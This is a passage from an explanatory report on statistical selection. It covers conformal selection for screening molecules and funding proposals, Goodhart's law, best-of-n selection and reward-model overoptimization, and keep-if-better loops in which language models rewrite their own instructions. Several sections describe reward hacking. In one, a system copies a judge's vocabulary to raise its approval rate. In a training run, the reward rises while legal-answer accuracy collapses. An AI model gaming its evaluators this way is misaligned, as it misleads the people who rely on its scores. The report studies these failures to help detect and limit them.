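| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 20% |
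| 5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 6 to 10 | Above 0.25 | More than 2.5 | More than 25% |

Conformal selection picks no molecules at a 5% target, two at 10%, and four at 20%. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It selects only candidates whose p-value is at most the target divided by the number of candidates, so it would pick one molecule at 10% and two at 20%. On the HIV data, Jin and Candès found that conformal selection kept the error rate close to the target and identified far more of the active molecules than Bonferroni did.

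The number of calibration cases limits how many candidates the lab can screen at once. With 99 cases, no p-value can be below 0.01. If the lab screened 1,000 molecules with a 10% target, it could select some only if at least 100 of them had the lowest possible p-value.

### What the error target guarantees

Conformal selection controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selections that are false. If the lab repeated the process many times with new calibration cases and candidates, the share of inactive molecules on its lists would average at most 10%. This holds even if the model predicts badly, although a bad model usually produces short or empty lists.

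The guarantee applies to the average over all batches, not to any particular batch. If the lab selects two molecules, the inactive share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. An empty list counts as having no errors, so the average can be lower than the share of selected molecules that are inactive. If the lab selects nothing in 80% of its batches and one molecule in each of the others, half of the selected molecules could be inactive and the average would still be 10%.

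The guarantee also does not apply to each molecule on the list individually. With the 20% target, adding the fourth molecule raises the expected number of inactive ones from 0.4 to 0.8, so the fourth could have about a 40% chance of being inactive, compared with an average of about 13% for the first three. These are rough estimates from only 99 cases. But if a follow-up study is worth its cost only for molecules that are at least 70% likely to be active, the lab should probably stop at three.

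### When calibration cases don't match the candidates

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that each candidate could just as easily have been one of the calibration cases. Jin and Candès point out that this holds if the lab tests a random sample from a library of molecules and then selects from the rest. Exchangeability often fails when the outcomes come from ordinary decisions.

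Calibration outcomes that arrive late can distort the p-value. Suppose a funder has 99 past projects, of which 40 will eventually fail, including seven that the panel scored higher than a new proposal. With complete outcomes, the proposal's p-value would be 0.08. If failures take longer to appear than successes, the funder may know of all 59 successes but only 20 failures, including three of the seven that scored higher than the proposal. Dropping the 20 projects with unknown outcomes would lower the p-value to (1 + 3) ÷ (79 + 1) = 0.05.

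A safer approach is to count a project as a success only if it succeeds within two years, and to calibrate only on projects at least two years old. Some selected projects will succeed later, so the eventual share of failures can only be lower than the two-year share. But older projects may be less like the current proposals.

Calibration cases may also come only from past choices, such as the students a college admitted. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) corrects for this by giving more weight to types of case that are more common among the new candidates than among the calibration cases. Suppose 66 of the lab's 99 calibration cases come from a familiar chemical family and 33 from a new one, while the new candidates are split equally. Each calibration case from the new family should then count twice as much as each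 one from the familiar family.

Take a candidate from the new family that ranks below seven inactive calibration cases, three from the familiar family and four from the new one:

weighted p-value = (2 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ (2 + 66 × 1 + 33 × 2) = 13 ÷ 134 = 0.097

The candidate's p-value rises from 0.08 to about 0.10. The proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule doesn't hold for weighted p-values, so Jin and Candès also developed a new way to set the cut-off for each candidate. Their weights can't correct for unrecorded reasons behind past choices, such as the tattoo that a judge noticed, or for types of candidate that nobody chose. A random audit of rejected candidates can supply the missing cases.

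A change in the pool after calibration is harder to notice because the new outcomes aren't known yet. If a funder's new programme attracts a different kind of applicant, and failures with high scores become twice as common, a list with a 10% target could contain up to about 20% failures on average. The funder can check for earlier changes by calibrating on old projects and applying the rule to a more recent batch with known outcomes, but this won't detect a change since that batch.

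Even a large calibration set can be a poor match for new cases if its cases come in groups. For example, a thousand patients from three hospitals are limited evidence about a fourth. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, assume only that the hospitals are exchangeable with one another and that the patients are exchangeable within each hospital. They replace p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 if the candidate is a failure, so a large e-value is evidence of success. One version of their method uses random subsamples, so its selections can vary from run to run. The other avoids this variation but typically finds slightly fewer good candidates.

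The guarantee also covers only the outcome the lab calibrated on. In a simulation from Mansouri and Arai (2026), *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, intervals contained a measured property 94.98% of the time but an unmeasured one only 10.07% of the time. They built the simulation to isolate this problem, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. But a funder that calibrates on second-year results and cares about results after five years could have the same problem.

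Mansouri and Arai also studied the problem using a public materials database. The models predicted how much energy it takes to form a material, but the decision depended on its band gap, an electrical property. Decisions based on the predictions alone were wrong for 20.3% of materials. Using the predictions for only the clearest 2.46% of cases and measuring the band gap of the rest reduced the error rate to 0.128%. This avoids about 20 mistakes for every 98 measurements, which is worthwhile if a measurement costs less than about a fifth as much as a mistake.

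### When candidates arrive one at a time

Conformal selection compares all the candidates at once, but applicants and molecules often arrive one by one. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, give an example with two candidates and a 10% target error rate. The first has a p-value of 0.1, so it qualifies on its own. The second has a p-value of 0.2, and when the lab reruns the rule on both, neither qualifies. Dropping the first molecule is a problem if the lab has already begun an expensive study of it, but not if the list is only a draft.

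Liu and colleagues therefore make every selection final but keep rejected candidates on a waiting list. Each candidate receives a fixed share of the error target when it arrives, and the shares add up to at most 1. The lab selects it when:

p-value ≤ target × candidate's share × number selected

With the shares that Liu and colleagues used, the first candidate gets 1%. At a 10% target, it would need a p-value of 0.001 or lower to be selected on its own. If ten candidates qualify together, its limit rises to 0.01. The number selected never falls, so the limits never fall, and every selected candidate stays selected.

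In a test on a recruitment dataset with a 20% target error rate, the method had selected about 80% of the qualified applicants after 200 people had applied, compared with about 10% for a version whose limits never rise. But the method doesn't learn from the outcomes of its selections, and its guarantee fails if the applicant pool changes.

Prediction intervals are also harder to justify when each choice affects the rule for the next one. In the simulation by Bao and colleagues, their method's intervals missed the outcome in only 7.62% of the selected cases, and they claimed to have proved that such intervals meet their target. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) gives a counterexample to this claim. A past case and the new candidate are not exchangeable, because if they had arrived in the opposite order, the earlier choices might have been different, and so might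 the current selection rule.

Sale and Ramdas restore the guarantee by using a past case only if every earlier selection rule would have treated it the same way as the new candidate. In one of their simulations, this left so few past cases that about 18% of the intervals were infinitely wide.

### Using outcomes as they arrive

If outcomes arrive while the lab is still choosing, it can use them to set later cut-offs. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, start from an existing method that works like a budget. Each decision is final, and the p-value cut-off used for each candidate counts as spending:

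total of all cut-offs so far ≤ target × number selected

(The number selected counts as 1 until the first selection.) With a 10% target and four selections, the budget is 0.40. If the cut-offs so far add up to 0.35, the lab has 0.05 left. If it then learns that two earlier candidates, each given a cut-off of 0.06, were successes, it gets back 0.12, because a success can't be a false selection. The lab now has 0.17 left for later candidates. This works even if outcomes arrive late or are known only for selected candidates, provided that the p-values are valid.

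The version for conformal p-values needs much better information, because it compares each new candidate with all past failures, including those the lab rejected. The lab must therefore learn the outcome of every candidate before it makes the next decision. A service that checks every item soon after a decision could meet this condition, but a research funder couldn't, because its outcomes take years and rejected proposals usually have none.

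Lu and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for this version, which limits the expected number of false selections divided by the expected number of selections, rather than the expected share of false selections on a list. To prove it, they let the budget grow only when a selected candidate turns out to be a failure, which can mean missing some good candidates. A less cautious version stayed within the target in their simulations, but they have not proved that it always will.

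Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, adjust the cut-off directly, and the basic adjustment needs outcomes only for the selected candidates. With a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off tightens by 0.9 of a step after a mistaken selection and loosens by 0.1 of a step after a correct one. These changes balance when one selection in ten is a mistake. The steps get smaller as more candidates are selected.

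Their guarantee holds for any sequence of candidates, including one from a changing pool, but it can be loose. With a 10% target and their recommended default step sizes, it still allows an error rate above 20% after 10,000 selections. They also prove that the error rate of each new selection approaches the target if the pool is stable and certain other conditions hold.

The method can also get stuck if a run of mistakes makes the cut-off so strict that the lab selects nobody. The lab then gets no new outcomes, so the cut-off never changes again. Humbert and colleagues prove that any useful method of this kind carries this risk if its guarantee covers every possible sequence. They suggest restarting the method with settings based on all the data collected so far.

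Their method also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next decision. A funder that chooses five projects a year and waits five years for results would make about 25 choices before the first outcome could change its cut-off.

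## What happens when selection against one evaluator gets stronger

A funder or a lab can choose more strictly with the same evaluator by raising the cut-off or letting more candidates compete for each place. Selection pressure is how strongly the choices favour high scores. If the only error in the scores is ordinary random noise, more pressure leads to better choices on average. With the funder's panel, which has a reliability of 0.5, the top-scoring proposal is worth 1.09 on average if 10 compete, 1.77 if 100 compete and 2.29 if 1,000 do. The winning score also overstates the winner's value by more as the number of competing proposals grows.

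Errors that favour a particular kind of bad candidate are more dangerous than random noise. Noise reduces the gain from selection, but these errors can turn it into a loss, because stronger selection picks more of the candidates the evaluator overrates.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart and lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the regressional form, the winner's score is partly luck. In the extremal form, score and value agree in the ordinary range but diverge at extreme scores. In the causal form, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and in the adversarial form, other people learn to exploit the measure. The first two can happen even when the evaluator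 and the source of candidates never change.

### A rare answer that scores too well

The simplest way to vary the pressure is best-of-n selection, in which a system draws n candidates from the same source, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example of a language model with three possible answers to a question:

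| Answer | Share of draws | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The evaluator ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but puts the rare bad answer slightly above both. Best-of-n therefore returns the bad answer if at least one of the n draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns the mediocre answer only if all n draws are mediocre, which happens with probability 0.49ⁿ.

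| Answers drawn | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick | Chance that the pick is the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

The first few draws help because they nearly always replace a mediocre answer with a good one. After four draws, there is little left to gain this way, but each further draw is another chance for the bad answer to appear. From 19 draws on, the system does worse than if it ignored the scores and picked an answer at random. The average score still keeps rising, so someone who watches only the scores will think the system is improving.

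An ordinary test of the evaluator would probably miss this. Across random draws, its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the true values, which under the normal model behind the square-root rule would mean 88% of the possible gain at any level of selection pressure. A test on 30 random answers would have a 55% chance of including no bad answers.

Gans uses the example to study training rather than best-of-n. This training changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more common. The result is the same as with best-of-n. The average true value falls from 0.74 towards 0.4 as the training puts more weight on the score.

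Evaluators for language models are likely to have such weak spots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator has had little chance to learn which of these outputs are good, so its scores can depend mostly on surface features such as length or an authoritative tone.

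### When more pressure helps and when it hurts

The effect of stronger selection depends on the average true value of the candidates at each score rank. With one draw, the pick is equally likely to come from any rank. As the number of draws, n, grows, the pick comes from nearer the top of the ranking, so its average true value approaches that of the highest-scoring candidates.

| Effect of more pressure on true value | When it happens |
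|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Average true value keeps rising with the score, right up to the top |
| Levels off | Above some score, better-scoring candidates are no better |
| Peaks, then falls | Average true value rises with the score over most of the range but drops near the top |
| Falls at once | True value and score rank already have a negative correlation in the whole pool |

The last row follows because going from one draw to two raises the average true value exactly when true value and score rank are positively correlated. A correlation measured on typical candidates therefore predicts whether the second draw raises the average, but the average could still fall with more draws.

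The size of the evaluator's errors matters much less than how they are distributed across the options. A constant error, like that of the panel that adds ten points to every proposal, does no harm however strong the selection is, as Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Gans's evaluator overrates the bad answer by only 0.24, but that is enough to rank the bad answer first.

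Wahi also calculates how best-of-n selection performs with two different evaluators on the same source of five possible outputs. A random output is worth 0.31 on average. The first evaluator overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the selected output's true value rises to 0.68 at eight draws and then falls towards 0.10. The second evaluator overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of all draws. The true value drops to 0.18 with two draws and 0.05 with four. Limiting the number of draws protects against the first evaluator's error but not the second's, because selecting from even two draws is worse than picking an output at random.

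Wahi describes a real system in which a change to the instructions raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, add another pattern, in which true value first falls and then rises. They also state a theorem that any bounded true value can change direction at most once as n grows. The theorem needs an extra condition, because true value can change direction twice. Suppose one answer in 100,000 in Gans's example has a true value of 1 and the highest score. The selected answer's average true value then peaks at four draws, falls to 0.40 after a few hundred, and climbs towards 1 after hundreds of thousands. The theorem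 holds if the average true value of answers at each score has a single peak or a single dip as the score rises, which may often be roughly true but needs checking.

### Rare but enormous errors

Random errors can also undo the gain if a few of them are enormous. Suppose the funder's panel judges every proposal perfectly, except that one in 1,000 gets a huge typing error in its favour. These errors are unrelated to quality, and they vary so much in size that the proposal with the largest one always wins. The winner is worth 1.52 on average among 10 proposals and 2.27 among 100, but only 1.19 among 1,000. Among 10,000 proposals there are almost always several typing errors, so the winner is worth no more on average than a proposal picked at random.

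Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as the sum of true value and an independent error. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates above a cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, and the true values have much lighter tails, that average approaches the average of the whole pool, because a very high score is then almost always the result of a very large error.

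Errors that are independent of true value can cancel the whole gain, but they can't make the pick worse than a random one on average. This is because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one with the same error. A result below the random baseline, as in Gans's example, requires errors related to true value.

An evaluator's errors can depend on true value in ways that are hard to detect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the average true value of selected candidates can fall without limit as selection gets stronger, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. This can happen if the worst candidates have rarer but much larger errors than the others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimisation does harm,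 from the weak form, in which it becomes useless.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, models trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most of their tests, including on 16,000 texts written by a language model. This makes enormous independent errors less of a concern, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. Strong selection can also do harm without heavy tails, as it does in Gans's example, which has only three possible scores, all below 1.

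### Scaling laws for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these curves by using a large "gold" reward model's scores as the true values, in place of human judgments. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, selected outputs with the proxies, and scored the selected outputs with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any number of outputs, they could measure true value at many levels of selection pressure.

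They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen outputs has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is about ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which gives 0.6 for four draws, 3.6 for 100 and 8.0 for 8,192. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score from training follows this curve:

gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks where ln d = α ÷ β − 1 and, according to the formula, falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

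The divergence doesn't measure pressure on the same scale for every method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training had to move the model further than best-of-n did to produce the same gain or the same harm. A peak followed by a decline doesn't always happen, and it is less common when the proxy is close to the true goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric explanation for both findings.

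The 2022 work didn't find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They assume that true values are normal with standard deviation σ, that the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and that a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one question. With a divergence of at most K, they prove:

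gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

When K is small, the pressure limits the gain, which matches the early rise in the older law. The number of comparisons limits it when K is large, so more pressure can't help without more comparisons. If the maximum gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

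Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so this test can't distinguish between the two logarithmic curves. The larger training sets covered more questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results show the benefit of adding questions but don't measure the effect of adding comparisons on the same questions.

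The theory explains the ceiling on the gain better than it explains the fall. To show that a gain of roughly this size is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each answer its correct expected value, given the comparisons. With such a proxy, extra selection pressure is wasted but harmless, for the same reason that the funder can safely pick the proposal with the highest correctly shrunk score. A fall therefore requires a proxy that gives answers incorrect expected values given its data, and collecting more data is only one way to fix that.

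### A training run in which accuracy collapsed

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded only three surface features of its answers: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length. The average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

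Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model gave a properly formatted yes or no 90.0% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. Its average response grew from 107 words to 193, and most responses hit the length limit before the line where the answer belonged. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut it off before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk haven't yet tested it with a higher limit, which would help distinguish these explanations.

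There is little evidence that the model got worse at law. When it answered, it was right 65.7% of the time after training, compared with 55.6% before, though the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered only five and got one right. It had little skill to lose, since its accuracy before training was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The size of the collapse depends on how missing answers are scored. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average falls only from 0.10 to about 0.03. For a client who needs an answer, the fall from 50.0% to 7.2% is the better measure.

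Sahoo and Shenk deliberately chose a reward that ignored correctness, so the run can't be used to estimate how often better-designed rewards fail. It does show that the reward can be a misleading measure of progress, because the rising curve gave no sign that the answers had disappeared.

### Finding the turning point

Only outcomes can show where more pressure starts to do harm. Wahi warns that true quality can start to fall before the score stops rising, so waiting for the score to level off is not a safe stopping rule. The evaluator's users need to buy some outcomes at several levels of pressure, and best-of-n lets them do this with a single pool:

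1. Draw a large pool of candidates and score them all, which is usually cheap.
2. Rank them by score and divide them into bands, with narrow bands near the top.
3. Choose candidates at random within each band and pay for their outcomes, sampling the top bands much more heavily than their size would suggest.
4. For each n, average the bands' true values, weighted by the chance that the pick comes from each band.

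If a band runs from a share a of the pool to a share b, counted from the lowest score, that chance is:

chance that the pick comes from the band = bⁿ − aⁿ

Suppose a company has 10,000 scored answers to a question and can pay experts to judge 200 of them. It has them judge 50 from each of four bands:

| Band, by score | Average true value | Weight when n = 1 | Weight when n = 10 | Weight when n = 100 |
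|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Next 40% | 0.75 | 40% | 35% | 0% |
| Next 9% | 0.85 | 9% | 56% | 37% |
| Top 1% | 0.45 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **Expected true value of the pick** | | **0.68** | **0.78** | **0.60** |

The company should draw only about ten answers. Going from 10 draws to 100 loses an estimated 0.18. If the company had chosen the 200 answers at random, only about two would have come from the top 1%, which supplies most of the picks when n is 100. If true values within each band have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the estimated loss is about 0.03 for the banded sample and 0.12 for a random one, so the company could easily have missed the loss with a random sample.

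A real test repeats this over many questions. Aouad and colleagues had gold and proxy scores for 8,192 answers to each test question, so they could estimate the result for every smaller n from the same answers.

Khalaf and colleagues automate the last step with a program called HedgeTune, which takes pairs of scores and true values and solves for the n at which extra draws stop helping. Plotting the whole curve is safer, because the program works only if the curve has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues also study a rule that draws n candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of answers. From about 50 draws on, a well-tuned version of this rule produced about 10% more true value than always taking the top scorer.

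The purchased outcomes must come from judges who don't share the evaluator's mistakes, or the test will confirm those mistakes. The company should also judge some new picks at the chosen n, because the highest point on an estimated curve is partly due to luck.

The test covers only levels of pressure with enough outcomes near the top. With 1,000 draws, 63% of picks would come from the top 0.1%, but only about five of the company's 200 judged answers do. The same limit applies to a funder whose past winners each beat 20 rivals. If cheap proposal-writing software brings it 1,000 applications for each place, it can't tell from its old outcomes whether the panel's favourites will still be good.

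## How errors build up over repeated rounds of selection

Some systems select repeatedly, making each round's candidates from the previous round's winner. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer messages into categories. A second model rewrites the first model's instruction, a program tests the rewrites on messages with known categories, and the best rewrite replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Engineers use the same kind of loop to improve the tools, memory and code of AI agents.

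Each round of a keep-if-better loop has four steps:

1. A proposer, usually a language model, writes several changed versions of the current one (the incumbent).
2. The loop scores these candidates and the incumbent on the selection set.
3. It subtracts the incumbent's score from each candidate's score to get the candidate's measured gain.
4. If the largest measured gain is above zero, that candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise nothing changes.

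Researchers call this rule greedy acceptance. The winner's measured gain is too high on average, for the same reason that the score of the funder's top proposal is. The error also carries into the next round, which starts from the winner.

### A loop that gets worse while it reports progress

Suppose the company's instruction is already so good that every rewrite lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point. The loop tests four rewrites per round, on new messages each time, and each measured gain includes independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test on 40 messages has about this much noise if, for 10% of the messages, one of the two instructions gets the answer right and the other gets it wrong.

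A rewrite looks better than the incumbent if its noise is above 1 point, or 0.2 standard deviations. The noise stays below that 58% of the time, so:

chance that the loop accepts a rewrite = 1 − 0.58⁴ = 0.89

Over 20 rounds, the loop accepts about 18 rewrites and loses about 18 points. The logged gains average 4.9 points per accepted rewrite and add up to about 86 points.

| Loop | Chance of acceptance per round | True loss over 20 rounds | Average gain reported per acceptance |
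|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidates | 89% | 18 points | 4.9 points |
| Four candidates, sixteen times the test items | 61% | 12 points | 0.8 points |
| One candidate | 42% | 8 points | 3.6 points |
| Sixteen candidates | Nearly 100% | 20 points | 7.8 points |

Using sixteen times as many test items cuts the noise to a quarter, or 1.25 points, but that is still larger than the harm the loop needs to detect. Adding more candidates makes the loss worse, because it is more likely that one of them will score well by chance.

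*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general rule that if all candidates do the same harm, the expected loss per round is that harm times the chance of accepting one. In the paper's data, candidates from one round share roughly half their noise variance because the loop compares them all with the same incumbent. With half the variance shared, the company's loop would accept a rewrite in about 73% of rounds and lose about 15 points.

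The company could notice this loss without extra tests. Each round scores the incumbent on messages drawn after it was chosen, so its score is unbiased. The incumbents' scores would fall by almost a point per round while the company logged repeated gains.

Real rewrites differ in quality. Suppose their true effects still average −1 point but have a standard deviation of 2. Greedy acceptance then loses about 0.1 points per round with the small test and gains about 0.9 with the large one. The best rule for a single round accepts the top candidate only if its measured gain is above a cut-off. If the noise is independent, the cut-off is:

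cut-off = average harm × variance of noise ÷ variance of true effects

For the small test, the cut-off is 1 × 25 ÷ 4, or 6.25 points, because the funder's correction shrinks a measured gain of that size to zero. A loop with this cut-off accepts a rewrite in about 31% of rounds and gains about 0.1 points per round. With the large test, the cut-off is only 0.4 points, so greedy acceptance is nearly as good.

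### A lucky incumbent raises the bar

Labelled examples are expensive, so most loops reuse one selection set in every round. The incumbent then keeps the score that got it accepted, including any luck. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% on messages but scored 66%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 63%, whose score has a standard deviation of 5 points, has a 27% chance of beating it. If the incumbent had scored its true 60%, the chance would have been 73%. For a rewrite with a true accuracy of 57%, the incumbent's lucky score lowers the chance from 27% to 4%.

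Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It blocks improvements as well as harmful changes. The effect is weaker if a rewrite is similar enough to the incumbent to get the same items right, because it benefits from some of the same luck.

Lock-in also limits the drift. If the company's loop, in which every rewrite is 1 point worse, reuses one selection set and each version's score has an independent error of 5 points, a rewrite must beat the highest score so far to be selected. On average, that happens at most about three times in 20 rounds, so the loop loses no more than about 3 points instead of 18. But the final incumbent's score is the highest of 81, and it overstates the incumbent's accuracy by more than 10 points.

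### Hu and Tang's experiment

Hu and Tang had two Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Every loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions, which the loop scored on a set of 16, 64 or 256 items that stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the accepted instructions on 600 held-out items.

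In exploratory runs, every candidate was scored on held-out items to measure the quality of the proposed rewrites. On TREC, between 75% and 100% of the first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average, depending on the model and task. The company's loop therefore describes the later rounds fairly well, except that real rewrites vary much more.

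Before the first run of the main study, the researchers wrote down five hypotheses. They ran each setting eight times with new held-out items. They took the model's mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the average results of greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16, 64 and 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy with 16, 64 and 256 items |
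|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7, 18.5, 24.2 | 17.3, 8.0, 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0, 19.8, 20.4 | 16.6, 5.4, 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6, 0.0, −0.5 | 13.2, 5.3, 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5, −1.1, 3.1 | 19.6, 12.2, 4.9 |

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the measured score rose 12.5 points in the 16-item loops, although the instructions had become slightly worse on average.

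Only the hypothesis about the final scores held up nearly everywhere.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Loops with 256 items gain more than loops with 16 | Supported on TREC (10.5 and 6.4 points more), but not on GSM8K (1.6 points more, p = 0.48) |
| Final scores are closer to held-out accuracy with 256 items | Supported in three settings (about 15 points closer); on Banking77, 10.5 points closer (p = 0.058) |
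| Loops with 16 items make the Banking77 instruction worse | Not supported (−0.6 points, with losses in four of eight runs) |
| A cut-off based on earlier runs beats greedy acceptance with 16 items | Not supported (2.1 points worse, p = 0.06) |
| Confirming the winner on a second set of items beats greedy acceptance with 16 items | Not supported (1.6 points worse, p = 0.19) |

The overstatement grew over the rounds, but at a slowing rate. After allowing for the luck of the starting instruction, the incumbent's score in the 16-item loops was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. The measured gain was 9.1 points too high for changes accepted in the first round and 5.2 points too high for changes that replaced an incumbent that had already won a round. This fits lock-in, since a lucky incumbent's error lowers the measured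 gain of whatever replaces it. The loops also stalled, as expected from the record-score argument. The 32 loops with 16 items accepted 69 changes in total, or about two each in 20 rounds, while those with 256 items accepted nearly five each.

It is less clear how many real improvements lock-in blocked. In exploratory runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that scored higher than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% after the tenth. On held-out items the share fell only to 16%, which suggests that the loops rejected many improvements. But nearly all of these late candidates were better by less than 1.8 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from zero in a test on 600 items.

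Drawing a new selection set each round removes lock-in and the protection that comes with it. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, loops with new sets accepted about twice as many changes as loops that reused one set (33 against 16) but gained less (14.4 points against 21.3). The drift calculation predicts this result when most candidates are harmful. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new items had fewer usable candidates per round.

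### Why stricter acceptance rules didn't help

Greedy acceptance accepts any measured gain above zero, so a stricter rule seems an obvious improvement. Hu and Tang tested three kinds:

- A significance test accepts the winner only if its advantage over the incumbent is unlikely to be chance.
- Select-then-confirm picks a winner on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
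- The pilot-calibrated rule shrinks the measured gains, using the average and spread of true effects in an earlier run, and accepts the best candidate if its shrunken gain is positive.

The rules did help when Hu and Tang tested them on single decisions with new items each time. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-calibrated rule raised it by 0.28, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful, and always picking the truly best option would have raised accuracy by 1.40 points.

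In complete runs on a reused selection set, this advantage disappeared. The 95% interval for the pilot-calibrated rule ran from 4.3 points worse than greedy acceptance to 0.1 points better, so any benefit is probably negligible. A likely reason is that lock-in already makes greedy acceptance strict after the first few rounds, so the extra strictness mostly affects the early rounds, when rewriting a crude instruction is most likely to help. On TREC, the significance test at the usual 5% level accepted two changes in eight runs of the smaller model, compared with 22 for greedy acceptance. The test finished 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one.

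Splitting the selection set further weakens select-then-confirm, because a set of 16 items leaves only eight for choosing and eight for confirming. From the second round on, the confirming half was also already used to help choose the incumbent.

### Larger models and two published optimisers

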